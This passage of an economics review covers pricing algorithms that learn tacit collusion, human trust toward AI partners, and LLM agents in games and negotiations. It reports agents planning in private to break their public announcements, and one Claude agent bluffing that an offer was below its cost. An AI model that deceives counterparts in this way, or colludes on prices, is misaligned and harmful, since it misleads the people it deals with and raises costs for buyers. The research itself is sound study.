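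e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)),

where pᵢ is its price. By the end of training, the firms' profits had covered an average of 30 percent of the distance from the competitive level to the monopoly level, at which the firms maximise their joint profit. If a unit costs 1 to produce and both firms charge the same, this corresponds to a price of about 1.56. The standard formula for buyers' benefit in this model then gives these amounts per potential buyer:

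| Prices | Each seller | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive, 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.715 | 1.161 |
| Both 1.56 | 0.257 | 0.635 | 1.150 |
| Both monopoly, 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.327 | 1.002 |
| One seller cuts from 1.56 to 1.51 | 0.260 for the cutter, 0.234 for the rival | 0.659 | 1.153 |

When both sellers raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.56, they earn 0.069 more together and buyers lose 0.080. The last row shows the most profitable price cut if the rival doesn't respond. It raises the cutter's profit for that period by less than 1 percent, lowers the rival's by 9 percent, and benefits buyers.

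At five points during training, Frick copied the programs, stopped the copies from learning and let them play for 50 periods to settle. Frick then made one program charge, for a single period, the price that would earn the most against its rival's last price. Both programs then returned to their learned rules. Frick compared that program's profit over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the price cut.

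| Periods of training | Cuts that didn't pay (95% interval) | Median gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% (35–49%) | 0.0012% |
| 20,000 | 32% (26–39%) | 0.0042% |
| 30,000 | 29% (23–36%) | 0.0071% |
| 40,000 | 31% (24–38%) | 0.0059% |
| 50,000 | 36% (30–43%) | 0.0029% |

Prices at the start were still close to the competitive level, where a cut gains nothing even if the rival doesn't respond, so the 41 percent there isn't a sign of punishment. The later rise from 29 to 36 percent fits Frick's account that some programs had learned to punish by then, but the intervals overlap, so the rise could be due to chance.

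The tiny gains are also weak evidence of punishment, because undercutting at these prices would gain little even if nobody reacted. A cut from 1.56 to 1.51 would then gain the cutter 0.9 percent in one period, or 0.009 percent averaged over 100 periods.

Rivals' responses to price cuts are better evidence. When a cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price for one period, and then both prices gradually returned to their old level. The programs can't track how long a punishment has lasted, because they store only the last prices. Instead, prices recover because the programs respond to a pair of matching low prices with slightly higher ones. In one simulation that Frick examined closely, prices recovered only after small cuts. After larger cuts, both firms' prices remained stuck near the competitive level.

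Of the price cuts that were unprofitable when made once, 83 percent were still unprofitable when repeated for five periods. With three firms, 30 percent of cuts were unprofitable at the end of training, and the average profit gain was 25 percent of the way to the monopoly level, instead of 30 percent.

### Collusion or a failure to learn?

Lillo and Macrì (2026), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, quote a common definition of collusion, under which firms reward each other for keeping to a high price and punish each other for departing from it. Prices can be high without collusion in this sense. Frick also tried an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which charged high prices whatever its rival did and got more than 80 percent of the way to monopoly profits in about 5,000 periods. At 80 percent, the common price would be about 1.74,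 and a firm could raise its profit by about 8 percent in every period by undercutting. Buyers would each lose 0.24 compared with the competitive price, three times as much as at a price of 1.56, even though neither firm was punishing the other.

Several results suggest that a failure to learn explains many of the high prices. In *Artificial intelligence, algorithm design, and pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) gave their programs enough economic knowledge to estimate what every other price would have earned in each period, and prices then usually fell to the competitive level. Lillo and Macrì describe work in which high prices arose even among programs with no memory, which can't punish a price cut because they have no record of it. They also cite a study that attributes high prices to poor exploration. In that study, simple programs stopped trying new prices too early, and more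 sophisticated ones didn't collude.

Frick's results support both explanations. In the cases that passed the test, the programs responded to a cut as the definition of collusion requires. But 64 percent of the final cuts were profitable, so in most cases a program was passing up a small profit. Each explanation is probably true of some simulations, and a single average price can't show which explanation applies.

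Buyers lose the same amount whether or not the algorithms have learned to punish undercutting. The difference matters to a seller deciding whether to undercut, because a rival that hasn't learned to punish is safe to exploit, at least until someone retrains it. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that firms might therefore not choose algorithms that can be exploited this way. Frick's simulations leave out that choice by treating both firms as already committed to their algorithms.

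In *Algorithmic pricing and competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2023) found that German petrol stations' margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. When a station adopted one but its nearby competitors didn't, its margin didn't change significantly. The rise took a couple of years, which fits gradual learning, but margins alone don't show whether the stations punished price cuts.

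### People punish for longer

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learners with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is like a pricing game with only a high and a low price. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator 12. If both defect, each gets 25. If both cooperate, each gets 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. They combined these three rewards for cooperation with four discount factors and trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners for each combination. The human data came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants.

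People cooperated more often on average than the Q-learners in all twelve combinations, and significantly more often in eight. With a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated in 60 percent of rounds and the Q-learners in 0.35 percent. With a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, the rates were 88 and 60 percent. Q-learners that explored much more during training cooperated in 91 percent of rounds in the second case, slightly more than people, but still almost never cooperated in the first, harder case.

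Where cooperation was most attractive, between 83 and 95 percent of people's strategies were versions of tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Q-learners trained with a single partner rarely learned grim trigger, which never forgives a defection. Many learned "win-stay-lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round. Like the programs in Frick's successful cases, it punishes a defection once and then cooperates again.

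How long the partner punishes makes a big difference to what a single defection costs. With a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who defects once during mutual cooperation changes the discounted payoffs as follows:

| Partner's strategy | Defector | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | +10 | −28 | −18 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −3.5 | −41.5 | −45 |
| Tit-for-tat, if the defector cooperates again at once | −15.2 | −19 | −34.2 |
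| Grim trigger | −125 | −163 | −288 |

These totals leave out buyers, who don't exist in this game. In a market, they would gain from the low prices.

Another strategy common among the Q-learners cooperates only after both players have defected. When both players use it, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each averages 36.5 if the reward for mutual cooperation is 48. A player who always defects against this strategy averages 37.5, but the partner's average drops to 18.5 and their combined average falls from 73 to 56.

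Kasberger and colleagues explain how Q-learners can end up with such an exploitable strategy. While both keep defecting, their estimates of defection's value may fall until cooperation looks better. If they switch to cooperation at about the same time, both earn a higher reward and learn to repeat the move. Both benefit, even though each has failed to learn that it would have earned more by defecting just then.

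The results also depend on how the programs train. When the researchers rotated partners within groups of ten, the exploitable strategy disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative one. But cooperation stayed below 10 percent except where the discount factor was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40.

An earlier version of the study, from 2023, included the language model GPT-3.5, whose cooperation rate didn't change with the reward or the discount factor. GPT-3.5 is old, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would set prices.

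### A tit-for-tat firm among human sellers

Normann and Sternberg studied markets in which people compete with a program. Each of three firms charged either 100 or 60, and 24 buyers each wanted one unit and would pay up to 100. The cheapest firm served everyone, and firms that tied shared the buyers equally. Each firm earned 800 if all three charged 100, and 480 if all three charged 60. If only one firm charged 60, it earned 1,440 and the other two earned nothing.

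In some markets, an algorithm ran one of the firms, and a participant who made no decisions received its profit. The algorithm opened with the high price, 100. After that, it charged 100 with a probability equal to the share of its two rivals that had just done so. If only one of them had, for example, it charged 100 half the time.

Each of the 309 participants played three games of 20 to 24 periods, with new competitors each time. In half the sessions, they knew whether an algorithm was present. In the others, they knew only that there was a 50 percent chance. In these uncertain markets, firms chose the high price 51 percent of the time in the third game if an algorithm was present and 22 percent if it wasn't. The average payoffs per period, calculated from the researchers' estimates for the middle of that game, were:

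| | Three people | Two people and the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm run by a person | 541 | 641 |
| Algorithm's firm | – | 631 |
| All 24 buyers together | 776 | 487 |
| Total | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The algorithm raised the sellers' combined profit by 289 per period, all of it paid by the buyers. The average price rose from about 68 to 80. Prices in the third game were also higher with the algorithm when participants knew whether they faced one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

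The firm using the algorithm earned less than its rivals because it sometimes kept its price high while they undercut it. Normann and Sternberg conclude that each firm would want a rival to adopt the algorithm first. In the table, though, the firm with the algorithm earns only 10 less than its rivals and 90 more than a firm in an all-human market, so a firm that expected nobody else to adopt the algorithm would gain by adopting it.

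The forgiving algorithm makes undercutting slightly more attractive. If the human players use grim trigger, the discount factor needed to deter a cut is 0.67 in an all-human market and 0.69 with the algorithm. But the algorithm also makes starting with a high price less risky, because one competitor is certain to do the same. Suppose a player thinks each human competitor is equally likely to use grim trigger or always charge the low price. Starting high is then worthwhile above a discount factor of 0.89 without the algorithm and 0.81 with it. The higher prices in the experiment suggest that this reduced risk mattered more.

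### Two programs selling the same shares

Lillo and Macrì found departures from equilibrium in a financial market. Two programs each had to sell 100 shares in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for later sales, and selling many shares at once costs extra. The sellers' combined earnings are highest when both spread their sales evenly, but each can gain by selling early, before the other's sales lower the price.

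A two-step version with the study's price effects shows the problem. The table gives each seller's cost in dollars, meaning how much less than the starting value of $1,000 it receives:

| Shares sold in the first step | Seller 1's cost | Seller 2's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 30.00 |
| 58 and 50 | 14.79 | 15.40 | 30.19 |
| 60 and 60 (equilibrium) | 15.20 | 15.20 | 30.40 |

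The buyers of the shares pay for whatever the sellers save. Selling at an even pace saves the sellers a combined 40 cents compared with equilibrium.

Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs of programs at each of three levels of random price movement. The programs used a neural-network version of Q-learning, and their only inputs were the time, their own remaining shares and the last price. With almost no random movement, both programs usually paid less than in equilibrium. With more random movement, this happened in only about half the runs. In most of the others, one program, typically the faster seller, did better than in equilibrium and the other did worse.

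These programs had little opportunity to punish each other. Each sale of 100 shares started afresh, so a program couldn't retaliate in one sale for losing out in an earlier one. It could only react to price changes within the ten steps, and random movements made it harder to tell whether the other program had caused a change.

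## Do language-model agents gain at each other's expense?

The pricing programs in the previous section learned from their own profits over thousands of periods. A language model usually enters a game or market without practice and decides what to do from its prompt, though the shapers in ShapeLLM were an exception. If one model earns more than another, it may be playing a strategy that any agent could copy, such as asking for a higher price, or it may be a stronger model that bargains better under the same instructions.

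Researchers can test for the first cause by giving the same model different instructions or information, and for the second by giving different models the same instructions. The second test measures the combined effect of all the differences between the models, including any strategies they use without being told to.

### One model among four of another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. Some groups ran on a single model, and others mixed two of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, the oldest of the three. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced in turn what it would do, and then chose its action after seeing all the announcements. Agents did not have to do what they had announced. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and earned.

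In one of the games, the diner's dilemma, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the person eating it, while a cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5. An agent that switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gets $5 more value from its meal but pays only $1.20 more, because the others cover the rest of the extra $6. It gains $3.80, the other four lose $1.20 each, and the total payoff falls by $1. In equilibrium everyone orders the expensive dish and nets $2, though each would net $3 if everyone ordered the cheap one.

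Groups of five GPTs or five Claudes averaged $2.00 each. Groups of five Llamas averaged $2.99 because they almost always ordered the cheap dish.

Three of the other games work as follows:

- In the El Farol game, going to a bar pays 10 if at most two of the five agents go and −5 if more do. Staying home pays nothing.
- In the fishing game, each agent catches up to five fish, but nobody gets anything if the group catches more than 15.
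- In the weakest-link game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5. It pays 2 for each unit of its own effort and receives 3 for each unit of the lowest effort in the group.

The next table shows payoffs when one agent in a group ran on a different model from the rest and announced first. Each cell gives the average payoff per round in a group running only the majority's model, then in the mixed group. The majority's payoffs and the totals follow from the lone agent's payoff and the reported gap between it and the others.

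| Game | Lone agent and majority | Lone agent's place | Each other place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Claude among Llamas | 2.99 → 5.99 | 2.99 → 1.95 | 14.95 → 13.79 |
| Diner's dilemma | GPT among Llamas | 2.99 → 4.15 | 2.99 → 2.60 | 14.95 → 14.55 |
| Diner's dilemma | Llama among GPTs | 2.00 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 2.37 | 10.00 → 10.30 |
| Diner's dilemma | Llama among Claudes | 2.00 → 0.02 | 2.00 → 2.62 | 10.00 → 10.50 |
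| El Farol | Claude among Llamas | 0.01 → 7.40 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 7.56 |
| Fishing | Claude among Llamas | 2.05 → 3.58 | 2.05 → 2.08 | 10.25 → 11.90 |
| Weakest link | GPT among Claudes | 5.00 → 3.79 | 5.00 → 3.84 | 25.00 → 19.15 |
| Weakest link | Claude among GPTs | 0.62 → 1.45 | 0.62 → 1.53 | 3.10 → 7.57 |

In the diner's dilemma, a lone agent that joins a group of Llamas gains at their expense. They lose more than it gains, so the total payoff falls. When a lone Llama joins a group of GPTs or Claudes, it loses, the others gain, and the total rises slightly.

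In the El Farol and fishing games, the lone Claude gained by taking what the Llamas left unused, which did not reduce their payoffs. In El Farol, the five Llamas announced that they were going to the bar but almost always stayed home, so Claude could go without crowding anyone out. In the fishing game, the Llamas caught about two fish each, which left room for nearly five more. In their discussion, Shi and colleagues describe the payoff gaps in El Farol as below 0.40, but their full results list a gap of 7.36 for this pairing.

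In the weakest-link game, everyone gains or loses together. Five Claudes playing together always chose the highest effort. A lone GPT among Claudes sometimes chose a lower effort, which reduced its own payoff about as much as theirs. A lone Claude among GPTs raised everyone's payoff. But when the Claude announced last, the GPTs' average payoff rose only to 0.79, so the improvement may depend on the order of announcements or on chance.

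### Did the stronger model win because it was stronger?

The gains in the diner's dilemma don't require a strong model. A one-line program that always orders the expensive dish would earn $6.80 among four diners who always order the cheap one, more than Claude's $5.99 or GPT's $4.15 among the Llamas. The payoffs imply that the lone GPT ordered the expensive dish in only about a third of rounds when it announced first. When it announced last, it ordered that dish almost every time and earned $6.31. The payoffs therefore differ mainly because of what the agents ordered.

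Breaking an announcement doesn't by itself produce a gain either. In this game, GPT agents playing each other and Llama agents playing each other both broke their announcements more than 96 percent of the time. The GPTs announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while the Llamas did the reverse and earned about a dollar more each. When Claude and GPT played together, they falsely announced the cheap dish at first and later became more honest. They all ordered the expensive dish throughout, so their payoffs stayed at $2 even as their trust in each other rose.

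Honesty also varied by game. Claude did what it had announced in every round of the weakest-link game with other Claudes, but broke its announcements 62 percent of the time in a game where one player has to volunteer for a lower payoff. When agents broke their announcements, they had often stated in their private plans that they would. This was true of more than 90 percent of broken announcements in the games where the models broke them most, but of fewer than 5 percent of GPT's in the volunteering game.

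Shi and colleagues think Llama loses in mixed groups because it treats announcements as promises, while GPT and Claude treat them as nonbinding. Some of their results fit this explanation poorly. When Llamas played together, they ignored each other's announcements of the expensive dish. A lone Llama also ordered the cheap dish more often among Claudes (about 52 percent of the time, judging by the payoffs) than among GPTs (about 31 percent), even though the Claudes mostly announced the expensive dish truthfully and the GPTs usually announced the cheap one falsely. Llama did adjust to the other players, since it ordered the cheap dish almost every time among other Llamas, but not enough to avoid the loss. The payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

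The result for groups of two Llamas and three GPTs is hard to reconcile with the rest. The Llamas averaged $4.38 and the GPTs $1.53, which would mean that the GPTs ordered the cheap dish about 90 percent of the time, although they almost never did so with one Llama in the group. Either a second Llama drastically changes GPT's behaviour or there is an error in the data, so the groups with a single outsider are better evidence.

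### A market where the model was assigned at random

The models in these games differ in both strength and habits. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the model, because it gave the same person's goods and instructions to a stronger model in one market and a weaker one in another.

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, recruited 69 employees for a week-long experiment in which AI agents bought and sold goods for them. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were real, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

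The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, including the one whose results counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants learned of this difference only after filling in a survey.

Opus did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sold each item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought each for $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

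A different price only moves money between the two sides. Suppose a seller would part with a lamp for $10 and a buyer would pay up to $30. They gain $20 between them at any price in that range:

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| $22.68, after the seller switches from Haiku to Opus | $12.68 | $7.32 | $20.00 |
| $20.23, after the buyer switches too | $10.23 | $9.77 | $20.00 |

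The last row assumes that the two effects can be added together. If so, they almost cancel when both sides upgrade, and the seller keeps only 23 cents of the advantage. A person who upgrades alone gains at the counterpart's expense, and the counterpart can recover the money by upgrading too.

The extra deals are what could raise the total. A deal that wouldn't have happened otherwise benefits both sides, provided the agents judge their owners' wishes correctly. But an Opus agent may also have taken some deals that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. Counting deals per user doesn't separate these cases. That would require comparing how much all the participants valued their trades in the Opus-only and mixed markets.

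People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by both models averaged almost exactly 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

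### Instructions to bargain hard

All the agents ran on Claude, so differences in the participants' instructions help test the effect of strategy. Some people asked their agents to be friendly, while one wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers were no more likely to sell their items. They received about $6 more per item sold, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the gap. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

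This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because the company assigned the models at random but people chose their own instructions. Those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways. Someone with a better bicycle, for instance, would ask a higher price anyway. With 69 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

Strategy may still matter. When Opus and Haiku each tried to sell the same lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down to $35. Part of the stronger model's advantage may therefore be that it chooses a better opening price, which an owner with a weaker model could specify.

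Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, addressed some of these weaknesses. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each of these small markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. How well an agent negotiated again depended more on its model than on its instructions. This is better evidence than the haggling preferences in Project Deal, because the experimenters themselves varied the instructions.

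The participants also ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. So for about two pairs in five, an agent would have pursued the book its owner liked less. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly. In such a market, a better interview could raise the total payoff without harder bargaining.

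In both experiments, a company tested its own models on its own staff. The company sells these models, and the results make them look worth buying. The participants were also colleagues trading for fun. A stronger model's advantage could be larger or smaller among strangers or between models from different companies.

### What happens when agents know each other's limits

Agents can also change their strategy because they learn something about the other side. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* by changing only the information in the prompt. The ten models they tested, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, had the goal of maximising their own gain. In most tests, every agent in a market ran on the same model, so none had a stronger model than the others. In the baseline, agents knew only how the others ranked the goods, or which buyers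 and sellers had the highest values and costs. In the comparison, they also knew the exact amounts.

In one setting, two agents trade goods. Suppose agent A has three apples and one pear, and agent B has one apple and three pears. A values each apple at 45 and each pear at 55, while B values each apple at 95 and each pear at 5. The researchers used these amounts and values, among others, but with different names for the goods.

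| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three apples for three pears | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| One apple for three pears | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers apples, asking for three pears per apple looks risky, because B would lose by accepting if it valued an apple at 55 and a pear at 45. Once A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain 80 from this trade and can demand it with more confidence. A then earns 90 more, B earns 190 less, and the total falls by 100.

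Several models behaved this way. In markets where the second agent had more to gain from such a demand, exact values raised the number of counteroffers GPT-6 Sol made that helped itself but reduced the total from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the largest possible total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5 percent. Across all the markets, GPT-6 Sol's total fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum.

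Other models became better at finding good trades. Claude Sonnet 5 raised its total from 72.1 to 85.6 percent of the maximum, and both sides gained. For models that had already found nearly all the available gains from rankings alone, exact values could mainly change how those gains were split. With ten goods instead of two, good trades were much harder to find, and exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models.

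### How both sides price themselves out of a trade

The losses were largest in double auctions, where buyers and sellers name their prices at the same time. Three buyers and three sellers each had one chance to name a price. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

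Take a single pair in which the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer:

| Seller asks | Buyer bids | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 75 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 55 | 75 | 65 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 65 | 55 | No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A seller that asks for more while the buyer's bid stays at 75 gains at the buyer's expense. If the seller asks for more and the buyer also bids less, they can miss a trade that would have benefited both. Suppose the seller will accept no less than 40, the buyer will pay no more than 80, and each knows the other's limit. Any price in that range is then an equilibrium if both name it, but the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one. This resembles the game of chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve.

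With exact values, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. Erdogan and colleagues report these totals as a share of the largest possible gain:

| Model used by all six agents | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
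| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The total fell for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents' prices still ranked them well enough to form pairs that could have produced over 99 percent of the possible gains. Almost all of the loss therefore came from pairs that should have traded but didn't. Most of the loss occurred when the buyer's value was far above the seller's cost, which left both sides the most room to push for a better price.

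The gain was more clearly one-sided when only one side had exact values. In a smaller test with four models, sellers received a larger share of the total when only they had this information and a smaller share when only buyers had it. The total could still fall, so a larger share didn't guarantee a larger payoff.

Each auction happened only once, so an agent that had priced itself out of a trade couldn't lower its demand and try again. The researchers also set the models to use little reasoning. More reasoning or repeated auctions might recover some of the lost trades, but the experiment tested neither.

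### More agreements, less equal splits

In the third setting, one seller and one buyer took turns proposing a price for a single item. Their total gain depended only on whether they agreed, not on the price. With a limit of four messages, exact information raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70 to 93 percent and so increased the total gain, but the splits became very unequal.

The order of moves largely decided who benefited. With only two messages, the first agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. In the agreements GPT-5.1 reached without exact information, sellers took 69 percent of the gain when they moved first and 27 percent when they moved second. With exact information, they took 97 percent and 0.4 percent. All the agents ran on the same model, so these differences came from move order and information. In equilibrium, the agent making the offer takes nearly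 all of the gain, and GPT-5.1's agreements were closer to that result with exact information.

Longer conversations made the splits more equal for several models, but not for Grok 4.7. With six messages and exact information, its sellers still took 99 percent when they moved first and 17 percent when they didn't.

Too little information can also leave both sides worse off. In one conversation, each agent knew only its own limit. Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4, and GPT-5.1 valued the item at 26.6. When GPT offered 25, Claude replied that this was below its cost, although its private notes correctly put the profit at 2.6. GPT concluded in its notes that Claude's cost was probably above 25, so it raised its offer to 26. That price would have gained Claude 3.6 and GPT 0.6, but Claude refused again and the conversation ended without a trade. One conversation isn't enough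 to tell how often bluffing backfires.

The researchers also tested every pairing of Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the double auctions, exact values reduced the total for all six pairs, by 4.9 to 14.6 percent of the maximum. The results were averaged over both assignments of roles, so they show how much the group lost but not whether one model profited from the other.

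Exact information was most useful to a mediator whose goal, unlike the traders', was to maximise the total. In some of the two-goods markets, another copy of the model played this role by proposing an exchange that the two traders could only accept or reject. With exact values, the mediator came close to the largest possible total for all four models tested. When the same models negotiated directly in those markets, they did better knowing only each other's rankings than knowing exact values.

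## Do people exploit cooperative AI agents?

People often defect on a program that tries to extort them, but some also defect on AI agents that treat them well. Researchers test whether they do this because the agent is a machine by comparing how people treat the agent and another person in the same game.

### As much trust, less in return

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (*Algorithm exploitation*, 2021) ran nine online experiments. Each participant played one game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent that imitated how people play these games.

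In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player with nothing. When the first player was a person who trusted them, 75 percent of second players chose the equal split. When it was an AI, 34 percent did. These choices imply the following average payoffs:

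| First player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the game at once | 30.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Person who trusts | 52.7 | 77.4 | 130.1 |
| AI that trusts | 23.6 | 89.9 | 113.5 |

A person earned more by trusting the second player than by ending the game, but the AI earned less. Trusting pays only if more than 43 percent (30/70) of second players choose the equal split. The AI's trust still nearly doubled the two players' total earnings, but all of the increase went to the second player.

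People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to act selfishly. That can't explain the second player's choice, which comes after the first player has already cooperated. Karpus and colleagues also asked participants to predict their partner's choice:

| Game | Expected cooperation from a person / AI | Cooperated with a person / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
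| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People's expectations of cooperation from the AI and from a person did not differ significantly in any game, but they cooperated significantly less with the AI in every game except the stag hunt. Among participants who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71 percent cooperated with a person and 54 percent with the AI. The researchers therefore concluded that people were exploiting the AI's cooperation rather than protecting themselves from the AI.

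The stag hunt tests whether people simply like to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperator wins 50 points to 0, but would have earned 100 by cooperating. Few people gave up the extra 50 points to win. Distrust may still play a small part, because among players who expected cooperation in this game, 98 percent cooperated with a person and 91 percent with the AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this difference to people being less confident in their predictions about the AI.

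They also designed a game in which the second player can let the first player decide how to divide $2. The second player takes a risk by doing this and can't gain from it, so it is an act of kindness. When a person had been kind, 43 percent of first players split the money equally, compared with 22 percent when the AI had been kind. Those who kept everything felt less guilty about exploiting the AI.

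### Who receives the machine's money?

Taking money from a program harms nobody if nobody receives its earnings. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that people reciprocated much more with a machine when they knew a person would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. When people were told nothing about the earnings, they showed little concern for the machine.

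People seem more willing to exploit an AI agent that represents an institution than one that represents a person. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and they still exploited it in the trust game.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) studied prisoner's dilemmas with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person in *Exploiting the machine*. Barreda-Tarrazona reports that people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with another person in one-shot games, but less likely to in repeated games. People may have treated the agent equally in one-shot games because it acted for a person, but that didn't prevent the lower cooperation in repeated games.

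The gap also depends on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with 604 people from the earlier experiments in the United States. Participants in Japan cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans and felt similarly about exploiting either.

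The researchers had expected at least some exploitation of AI in Japan too. They mention the Buddhist belief that objects can have souls, but also a review that found less positive views of robots in Japan than in Western countries, so the reason for the difference remains unclear. They collected the Japanese data in mid-2021, before chatbots became common, and attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

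### Bots that pass as people

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, separated the effect of a partner's behavior from the effect of whether people believe the partner is a human or a bot. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and misled about half of them about which one they were playing. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

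People cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with other people. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. Bots therefore drew more cooperation than real people only when they passed as human. Bots that people recognised drew as much cooperation as human partners only late in the game, after cooperation between people had declined.

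The difference wasn't significant in the first round but was in the second and third, even after the supposed bot had cooperated. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this had no effect. People probably lost out as well as the bot, because those who cooperated more also tended to earn more.

The bot's learning may have added to the problem. When people defected, the bot lowered its target payoff, which made it less likely to seek mutual cooperation. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that trust fell in a newer experiment with over 3,000 participants.

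Hiding an agent's identity could restore cooperation, but only by deceiving people. Karpus and colleagues warn that it could also lead people to exploit other people, if they suspect that any partner might be a machine.

### Algorithms trained on how people treat people

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues had 1,847 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a person, an "imitator" or an "optimiser". The imitator copied choices that people had made against other people. The optimiser had learned to maximise its own payoff by playing against the imitator. Participants knew which kind of opponent they faced.

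Each player earned 90 points for mutual cooperation and 40 for mutual defection. A lone defector earned 120 and the other player nothing. These were the average payoffs per round:

| Chance of another round | Opponent | Participant | Opponent's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Person | 57.2 | 57.2 | 114.4 |
| 40% | Imitator | 59.9 | 46.2 | 106.1 |
| 40% | Optimiser | 37.1 | 47.2 | 84.3 |
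| 55% | Person | 61.4 | 61.4 | 122.7 |
| 55% | Imitator | 64.5 | 47.1 | 111.6 |
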